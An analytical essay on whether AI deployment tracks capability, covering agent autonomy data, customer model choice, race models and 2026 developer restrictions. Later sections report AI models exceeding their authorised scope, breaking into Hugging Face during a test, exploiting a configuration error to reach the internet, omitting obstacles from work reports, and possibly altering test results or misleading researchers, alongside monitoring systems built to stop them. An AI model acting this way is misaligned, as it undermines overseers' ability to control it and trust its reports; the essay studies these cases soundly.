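We can't tell how often people let an agent work alone just from its ability to do so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this with data from the company's programming agent Claude Code and from other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. The study measures the length of a "turn", which runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

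The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and later fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. It concludes that people were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

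Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the work and interrupting when needed.

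Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to gradually growing trust. Some of the rise could instead come from cautious users leaving. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and nobody ever changes their habits. If 50 of the 80 cautious users stop using the product, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve automatically, so the rate doubles to 40 percent. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from each cause.

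People were also less involved in harder work. In the data from other companies, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. This fits Gwern's argument that checking every step becomes less practical as the software does more of the work. But Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

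Overall, 73 percent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones or see checks that customers made later. With those reservations, the figures are mixed evidence on Karnofsky's prediction that people would let AI act only when very confident that it was safe. Many users stopped approving individual actions quite early, but mostly where they could undo a mistake.

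Programmers have adopted AI agents quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub where coding agents are active has more than doubled since late 2025. Adoption has been much slower in other fields. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

Customers who keep a person involved in agents' work may have judged the agents' reliability correctly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that inside OpenAI, whose staff know the technology well, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic calls the gap between what agents can do and what people let them do a "deployment overhang", but this may overstate what agents can do without help.

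### Tool World and Agent World

If people do hand over more work to AI, the economic gain could be very large. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the policy research organisation RAND, tried to quantify the dispute between Gwern and the defenders of tool AI. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates two extreme economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as people do, and companies can make more of them by buying more computing power.

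Both economies follow a standard growth model in which researchers produce ideas and ideas raise output. New ideas get harder to find, so growth depends on adding researchers. Tool World can add them only as fast as the human population allows, while Agent World can also add AI researchers. Agent World grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of the simulations, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

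Sytsma variously reports that Agent World's economy in 2045 is on average three times, 3.6 times or nearly four times the size of Tool World's. The typical ratio is smaller, because the average includes a few simulations in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. If Tool World grows at 2 percent a year and Agent World steadily grows 2.6 percentage points faster, Agent World's economy is about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. With a steady 3.8-point advantage, it is 2.1 times as large.

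Sytsma assumes that AI safety has been solved in Agent World and that the transition costs nothing. He therefore presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits, not as a forecast. By his estimate, the safety or stability of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth.

The comparison is less useful for isolating the value of autonomy, because Tool World has narrow, specialised systems while Agent World has general intelligence that companies can copy. Neither world includes the general adviser that Karnofsky had in mind, which could reason about anything but would leave every action to a person. Some of Agent World's advantage must come from its more capable AI rather than its freedom to act. Sytsma's model also contains no competition between AI products. It shows why a government or an investor might want agents, but an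 individual customer will weigh the agents on sale against the cost of checking their work.

### Selection or general improvement?

The increase in time horizons was too fast to have come directly from customers choosing among existing models. GPT-5 had the longest horizon of the models in METR's series released by August 2025, at 3.6 hours on the larger set of tasks. If every customer had switched to GPT-5 and developers had released nothing else, the average horizon in use could not have risen above 3.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later, so the increase beyond 3.6 hours had to come from new models.

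Competition may well be why developers built those models, and Hendrycks could reasonably say that his argument requires only this. Other possible reasons include better research methods and help from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

Selection could still matter among models sold at the same time. In February 2026, customers could choose between Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, and GPT-5.3-Codex, with 6.5 hours. If customers choose models for their ability to complete long tasks, use of Claude Opus 4.6 should have grown faster, after accounting for price, speed and publicity. The 80 percent horizons were closer, at 70 and 47 minutes, so customers who care about reliability would have had less reason to switch. Comparing two models isn't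 enough to show whether customers select this way, but usage records for dozens of models might be.

Even with those records, it would be hard to tell whether customers were choosing models for general capability or for long tasks, because general capability and time horizon rise together. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five more points on Epoch's capability index go with a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. A customer who picks the smartest model to answer medical questions therefore also gets the best planner, and planning ability would then spread as a side effect of selection for general ability. Comparing models with similar general scores but different horizons would help separate the two. If customers prefer the model with the longer horizon, they are probably paying for the ability to complete long tasks.

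There is good evidence that some users value agents highly. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. In a separate question, the median was 40 percent of the team's staff. But the researchers were comparing having agents with having none. They might value an agent that asks before taking risky steps just as much as one that doesn't.

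A developer could test this by offering one model at the same price in two versions, one that asks before any action that is hard to undo and one that goes ahead without asking. It could assign new customers to the versions at random and count how many in each group renewed, switched version or left for a rival. If more customers renewed with the version that doesn't ask, that would be direct evidence that customers select for acting without approval, since both versions would be equally capable. If renewals were equal, developers could make their agents ask without losing customers.

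## 2024 to 2026: which models customers chose

Purchase records can test whether customers move to the most capable models on sale, as we would expect if deployment follows capability. This is a simpler question than whether customers prefer agents that act without asking. Many customers adopted new models within days of a launch. But on the marketplace with the most detailed public records, about nine tenths of the work in late 2025 went to models clearly weaker than the best one available.

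### Records from a marketplace

That marketplace is OpenRouter, which lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Developers can switch models there with little effort, so if customers follow capability closely anywhere, they should do so on OpenRouter. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's daily figures on prices and tokens with records of firms that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It measures capability with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, built from eight tests of science, mathematics, programming and similar skills.

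The median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 in December. The journal version of the study, as quoted in the newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, concludes that firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall". Part of the rise needed no change in customers' preferences, because developers kept releasing better models. OpenRouter's ten most used models in December accounted for about 60 percent of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. The best model in December scored above 0.7, but customers got 90 percent of their tokens from models that scored about 0.6 or less.

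The average score of the models people used was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, but 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Prices varied even more. People paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), but only 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. A mistake in a contract can cost far more than a badly ranked web page, so the seriousness of the work is a poor guide to what people will pay for a model.

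OpenRouter's customers are unusual in that many are young companies that build apps. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that the platform handles just under 1 percent of the market for running language models. OpenRouter's records are therefore better evidence of how choices differ between tasks than of any company's share of the whole market.

### What customers did when a new model appeared

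When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. The same thing happened when Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is close to an ideal test of the first proposition, because the older and newer models came from one company, cost about the same and were on sale together. Most of the shift in use was towards the more capable model, although demand for the older one remained substantial.

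Whether this was selection depends on what counts as a competitor. If each model is a separate competitor, customers selected the newer Claude over the older one. If the competitor is Anthropic's whole line of models, customers stayed with Anthropic and the line changed, which belongs in the second term of the Price equation rather than the first, which measures selection. Competition between developers had little to do with the immediate switch.

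Two launches succeeded more because of price and speed than capability. Gemini 2.0 Flash was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, and it mostly attracted new use rather than taking it from rivals. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model that was free in a popular programming app and gained a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week. Use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend, so their shares fell because total use grew. Demirer and colleagues could only compare use before and after each launch, and they acknowledge that other events around the same time might have affected the results.

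On Azure, where firms could be counted, the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 immediately and steeply reduced the share of customers using the two models that had been most popular.

OpenRouter's *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens and examines which users stay. It groups users by the month they first used a model. About 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to solve certain problems, and that developers then built their software around them. Another possible explanation is that the first people to try a model are the most committed users. If the first explanation is right, a model can keep many of its customers after a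 stronger rival appears, because it was the best available when they needed one.

The study also found that models trained to reason step by step went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Customers may well have wanted reasoning, but developers were also building it into most of their new flagship models, so anyone who wanted a recent model increasingly got reasoning too.

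### How much price matters

Economists measure sensitivity to price by elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity β is constant, the quantity Q depends on the price P as

Q ∝ P^β

Across all the models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use (an elasticity of about −0.05 to −0.07). They conclude that demand is relatively insensitive to price. However, a comparison across models can't show how customers would respond to a price change, because better models usually cost more. If a strong model at $10 and a weak one at $1 get equal use, price seems to make no difference, but the strong model might still lose half its customers if its price rose to $20.

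Demirer and colleagues separated the effect of price from that of quality by studying open models, which anyone may download and run. Several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices, so its quality stays nearly constant while the price varies. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means a seller who cuts its price by 10 percent gets about 12 percent more use. When they ignored differences between models, the estimate was −0.55.

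The larger figure measures how people choose between sellers of the same model, and they probably switch less readily between different models. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured price sensitivity comes from the software. Neither study estimates how much capability a customer would give up for a lower price.

Open models cost almost 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark score, but closed models still handled about 75 percent of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025. This suggests that customers care about something the score doesn't measure, perhaps reliability, privacy or the seller's reputation. Among the open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones. But small models are the easiest for a company to run on its own computers, where OpenRouter can't count their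 use.

### What companies report and pay for

Much of the other evidence comes from investors with a stake in the result. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. Both have also invested in OpenRouter, and an a16z partner helped write the OpenRouter study. Two of the four economists in Demirer's group work at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, and another has a post at Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

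In early 2026, a16z published a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, 75 percent of Anthropic's customers were running its newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Only 46 percent of OpenAI's customers were running GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro, and many companies said their older models "work well enough". The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than two months after Sonnet 4.5. Still, the survey shows that many large firms don't upgrade as soon as they can.

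The survey also found that 81 percent of companies used models from at least three families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. That could make it easier to move work to whichever model is best. The Azure records suggest that much of this variety is experimentation. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still did over 90 percent of their work with a single model.

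Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, tracks how many of its customers pay each AI developer. In January 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), 19.5 percent of those customers paid Anthropic and 35.9 percent paid OpenAI. By April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Anthropic led with 34.4 percent to OpenAI's 32.3 percent. Anthropic gained almost 15 points in those three months and OpenAI lost fewer than four, so most of Anthropic's new customers had probably either never paid OpenAI or kept paying it.

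Capability alone probably doesn't explain the change. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader and noted that Claude's users had recently had frequent outages. It also noted that Anthropic earns more when customers use expensive models, even where cheaper ones would do, so it could be hurt if customers cut costs.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a November report on companies' spending, concluded that for now "money follows capability". It estimated that Anthropic's share of what companies spend on direct access to models had risen from 40 to 55 percent in a year. OpenAI's had risen from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's had fallen from 21 to 9. Developers of frontier models received 69 percent of what companies spent on using AI, up from 50 percent a year before. However, these developers also sell small, cheap models,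 so their total revenue doesn't show how many customers bought the most capable ones.

Each investor's figures put the company it had backed in first place. This may be due to different methods rather than bias, since a16z asked only large companies about their total spending on models, while Menlo's shares cover only direct access.

### Money, tokens and customers

Which model leads can depend on what is counted, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose 100 customers each use one of three models. The strongest model costs $10 per million tokens, an open model costs $1, and an older, well-known model costs $3.

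| Model | Customers | Millions of tokens | Spending | Share of customers | Share of tokens | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 25 | 200 | $2,000 | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| Open | 25 | 700 | $700 | 25% | 70% | 23% |
| Older | 50 | 100 | $300 | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Each model leads on one measure. If the developer of the strongest model halves its price and customers use each model as much as before, the strongest model's share of revenue falls from 67 to 50 percent. A model's revenue share can therefore fall even when no customer has left.

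Real differences can be just as large. In the OpenRouter study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and processed roughly one and a half times as many tokens, so it brought in about 21 times as much money. Menlo Ventures estimates that open models account for 19 percent of companies' use but only 4 percent of their spending. If both estimates cover the same purchases, open models cost about 82 percent less per token than closed models.

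Ramp's index counts a business as an AI user if it pays any amount for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the businesses in Ramp's sample met that standard in September 2026. A firm with a single subscription counts as much as one that spends millions, so the index is a better measure of how many firms chose a model than of how much work they gave it.

Token counts give more weight to agents, which may read whole software projects before changing a line. Menlo Ventures reports that agents now generate 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use follows the working week and falls sharply at weekends. Both findings would make sense if people start most agents during office hours and then supervise them. Agents' high share of tokens is therefore good evidence that customers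 use them, but weak evidence that customers want them to work unsupervised.

### Reasons to keep a weaker model

Switching models can take more work than the new model is worth. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47 percent of their companies had replaced the model in a working application. Of those companies, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 45 percent had to rework the application or return to the old model because performance dropped. Engineers write instructions and tests for one model, and a new model may respond to them differently even if it is better overall.

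Suppose switching to a better model costs a company $24,000 in engineers' time, and the better model is worth an extra $3,000 a month. The switch pays for itself after eight months. If a still better model appears every four months, the company will do well to skip some releases. It may then sensibly spend much of its time using a model it knows is not the best.

Companies also send routine work to cheaper models and use large models for only part of the work. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses small, specially tuned models to match freelancers to jobs and keeps large models for open-ended tasks. Adobe has a cheap model select the relevant information for its marketing agent before a larger model handles the request.

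The strongest model is sometimes not the best at the job. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes a test by Rui Yang Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built a system of agents to resolve errors in suppliers' invoices and ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The premium combination, with the strongest reasoning model, resolved 91 percent without human help, while a budget combination resolved 95 percent and a mid-priced one resolved them all. Every failure involved detecting duplicate invoices, where the premium model hedged on borderline matches that a simpler model flagged.

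The premium combination failed on only four invoices that the mid-priced one resolved. If the two had been equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these invoices, the premium one would have failed on all four with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. With four combinations to compare, a gap this size could easily be luck, and Teo acknowledges that the sample is small.

If capability means success on the task, the mid-priced combination was the more capable one for these invoices, so even a larger test with the same result would not show that capability is unimportant. The test is better evidence that general scores are a poor guide to particular jobs, so a customer who buys by reputation can miss the model that would do the job best. Choosing the cheapest parts can also fail to save money. When the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read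 the documents, the reasoning model used about 68 percent more computation per invoice because it had to clean up messier text first.

Some people preferred an older model for reasons unrelated to work. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users complained that it seemed cold, and some compared losing GPT-4o to losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

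That figure suggests the protesters were a small minority, though it probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because free users couldn't select it and paying users had to look for it in a menu. The protests still extended the model's life by about six months. Hendrycks had predicted something similar, that an AI system might last longer because its users felt sorry for it. These customers valued GPT-4o's warm manner, a propensity, more than GPT-5's extra capability.

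### Where capability decides

Programming is the clearest case of customers following capability. On OpenRouter, programmers used models with the highest average scores, and for most of 2025 they moved from each Claude model to the next almost immediately. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60 percent of spending on programming there for most of the period, probably because a programmer's time costs much more than the model. If a stronger model costs $2 more per task but saves ten minutes for a programmer who earns $90 an hour, the extra $2 saves $15 worth of the programmer's time.

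Even programmers care about price, as the success of Grok Code Fast 1 shows. The same $2 would be wasted on translating a simple product description if a cheap model already does it well. Customers seem to pay for more capability only until a model is good enough for the task. After that, they choose by price, speed or manner. By late 2025, many models were good enough for translation, trivia and much routine office work. But even the best models still often failed at difficult programming and other open-ended work, so a better one was worth paying for.

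These open-ended jobs also require the most planning. Customers can use less capable models for most of their tasks and still reward the developer whose model best handles the longest and hardest ones, because they will pay the most for improvements there. This favours long-horizon planning more strongly than you would expect from the average score of the models in use. The demand could shrink if cheap models became good enough for those jobs too, unless customers then found harder ones to delegate.

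## 2023 to 2026: which models developers released and which they held back

Customers can choose only among the models that developers sell, and developers don't always release their strongest models about as soon as they have them, as they would if deployment followed capability. Google held models back before ChatGPT, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also kept strong models or features from customers who would probably have paid for them. Google's caution lasted about three years, while the 2026 delays that have ended so far lasted weeks or months.

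### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure on developers as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

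Suppose one team has c = 0.9 and s = 0.5, and another has c = 0.6 and s = 0.1. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the less capable team wins, and it has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the more capable team had won, the chance would have been 50 percent.

This case illustrates the scoring rule, but teams that anticipate each other's choices would not end up there. The more capable team would cut its precautions just enough to stay ahead. How far it must cut them depends on the enmity e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the weaker team has to lower its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety, so it can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win,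 it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as the second amount is at least as large, so the leader can afford

s = Δ/e

or total safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 percent.

The most capable team wins in every equilibrium that Armstrong and his co-authors calculate, so the danger in their model comes from leaders who neglect safety to stay ahead rather than from reckless outsiders who overtake them.

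Adding teams can make this worse. If nobody knows any team's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the highest possible capability. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, safety is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five.

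Information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of a disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability. A team that learns it is weak would seldom win at its current level of safety, so it loses little by taking more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has a single race with one winner and no customers. Real developers sell one AI system after another, and they can also sell a restricted version or keep a finished system for their own use. Safety precautions always slow teams down in the model, but some real precautions improve the product. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and people preferred it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest extending the model to include levels of enmity that differ between teams, uncertainty about safety levels, and a race that unfolds over time.

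### Short leads

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of general capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has since changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Epoch measured how long each model led, so some of the changes may be a company's new model overtaking its older one.

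A leading developer that delays a release by two months can therefore expect to lose first place. In the race model, the leader also takes the most risk when its lead is small. A public ranking may add to the pressure by showing each developer how close its rivals are, although customers need it to choose well.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions for more capable models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model, in which a smaller lead means less safety.

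The best argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone, with rivals close behind, may only lose the market to a less careful developer. But when most leads last a few weeks, the exception could apply most of the time. If several developers adopted the exception, each could use the others' continued development as its reason not to pause.

### Restricted models and features

Even so, Anthropic restricted a strong model two months later. In April it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in a programme called Project Glasswing were using the model to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly number before Mythos. Other AI systems may have found some of these,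 but the timing suggests that early access gave defenders a head start. By November, Anthropic was also selling a newer line of models, Claude Fable.

OpenAI restricted one ability of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

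In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it, and began releasing the model two days later. A limited number of organisations got access first, and OpenAI promised it to all paying customers within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

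Since October, OpenAI has sold more models at the Critical level and tightened the limits on what they will do. It released GPT-6.1 Terra to all paying users on 27 October, eight weeks after it first designated a model as Critical. Terra has the protections built for Astra and costs only $1 per million input tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI tested it on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default restrictions, and acknowledged that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Most customers therefore got less help with security from a more capable model, which is clear evidence against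 the claim that developers release the capabilities they build, though only for a narrow set of abilities. For other work, customers got a stronger model at a 20 percent lower price.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI withheld the model because of how it tended to behave, whereas it had restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber features because of that model's capabilities.

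OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months later. The delay probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with only one product. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.1 Sol, and in October it added Terra, which OpenAI said matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token.

The replacement did not improve on earlier models in every way that had worried OpenAI. Infobae reports that both GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they met when they report on their work. They also did worse in early tests at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse requests and said it was investigating the omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be more honest about its work than the version OpenAI shelved, since the published comparison is with the older GPT-6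 Astra. But the case shows that a developer can delay a model over a problem and then release a successor that still has some of it.

More encouragingly, OpenAI says Terra is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, and also more likely to stay within the task it was given and to admit what it could not do. A developer can apparently improve capability and this kind of behavior together, at least sometimes.

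Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to go public. The timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI's internal discussions would show whether it chose the date because of competition.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice. In August it paused work that included training for Astra and its successors, after its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. In September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally.

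ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this about three weeks later, on 23 October. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and plans to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave the models some connection to the internet.

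The September pause lasted eleven days, less than a quarter of the typical seven-week lead. It shows that a developer will accept a short delay under competition, but it is little evidence of whether one would accept a delay of six months. The block on internet access may matter more. Agents in training can no longer practise on live websites, and if simulated sites are a poor substitute, OpenAI may be giving up some capability for as long as the block lasts.

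### Models that only the company uses

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for the next model. A withheld model can therefore influence many later models.

Suppose a company sells model A, which can complete 16-hour tasks and uses 90 percent of the company's computing power. The other 10 percent goes to model B, which can complete 40-hour tasks but is available only to staff. B does more of the work on the next model, so we might credit B with 60 percent of the successor and A with 40 percent. The average task length, weighted by computing power, is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 40 = 18.4 hours. If the successor can complete tasks of 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 40 = 30.4 hours, the second term of the Price equation is zero and the whole increase of 12 hours counts as selection, none of which would appear in sales records. The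 60 percent is a guess, and real companies would find it just as hard to say how much of a new model came from each older one.

The gap between what companies use and what they sell seems to have grown. Mills's Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame's account of it, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models are better than anything on sale at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests. Some may never be released. The companies have discussed keeping future frontier models in-house or stopping the training of more advanced ones, but have announced neither as a general policy.

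These accounts come mostly from unnamed employees, who may see the most worrying cases. But some public evidence suggests that the unreleased models are very capable. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its mathematical library said they had verified it. Their check confirms one piece of mathematics but doesn't show whether the model stays within its instructions.

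A company also loses less by withholding a model if it can use the model internally. Google earned little from LaMDA while it kept the chatbot in the laboratory, but a company whose unreleased model speeds up its own research gets much of the benefit without selling the model. Developers may then hold back strong models for longer, which would make the models on sale a worse guide to what the companies have.

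### How much research AI does

OpenAI has begun using its models to help make new ones. Astra was the first model trained with significant supervision from other AI models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's framework.

The blogger thezvi describes the five tests behind that rating in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, the model must use the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment to find the cause. In another, it must reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The other three are writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, improving an already trained language model, and competing on machine-learning problems. The blogger thinks the tests are too few to give a full picture, but good enough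 when combined with experience of using the model. A computer can score the results of all five, and METR found models much weaker at research that depends on judgement.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published estimates of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if those models overrated their contribution or undercounted people's corrections. OpenAI's success rates for individual research tasks rose more gradually between March and October.

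Neither company's estimates show how much faster research has become. Suppose Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of working time. If Claude did its part instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The remaining work limits the speedup (Amdahl's law again), so the company has a reason to hand more of it to Claude. The true effect could be smaller if people have to redo some of the work Claude leads, or larger if Claude also helps with work that people lead.

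Selection inside a company may favour autonomy more strongly than the market does. Researchers who choose a model for its output have an obvious reason to prefer one that can run experiments overnight, and OpenAI's researchers valued their best agents highly in a company survey. But the company also sees when its models go wrong and bears much of the resulting harm. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block internal use. Before widening internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

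A model used for research could influence its successors in ways that are hard to see. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes, describes how a model might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each change could look like ordinary work, and any that passed the checks would weaken the safeguards on later models. Harris's mathematical model assumed that AI systems design their successors while people control the computing power. Companies are moving partway toward this, though people still set the research priorities and review the results.

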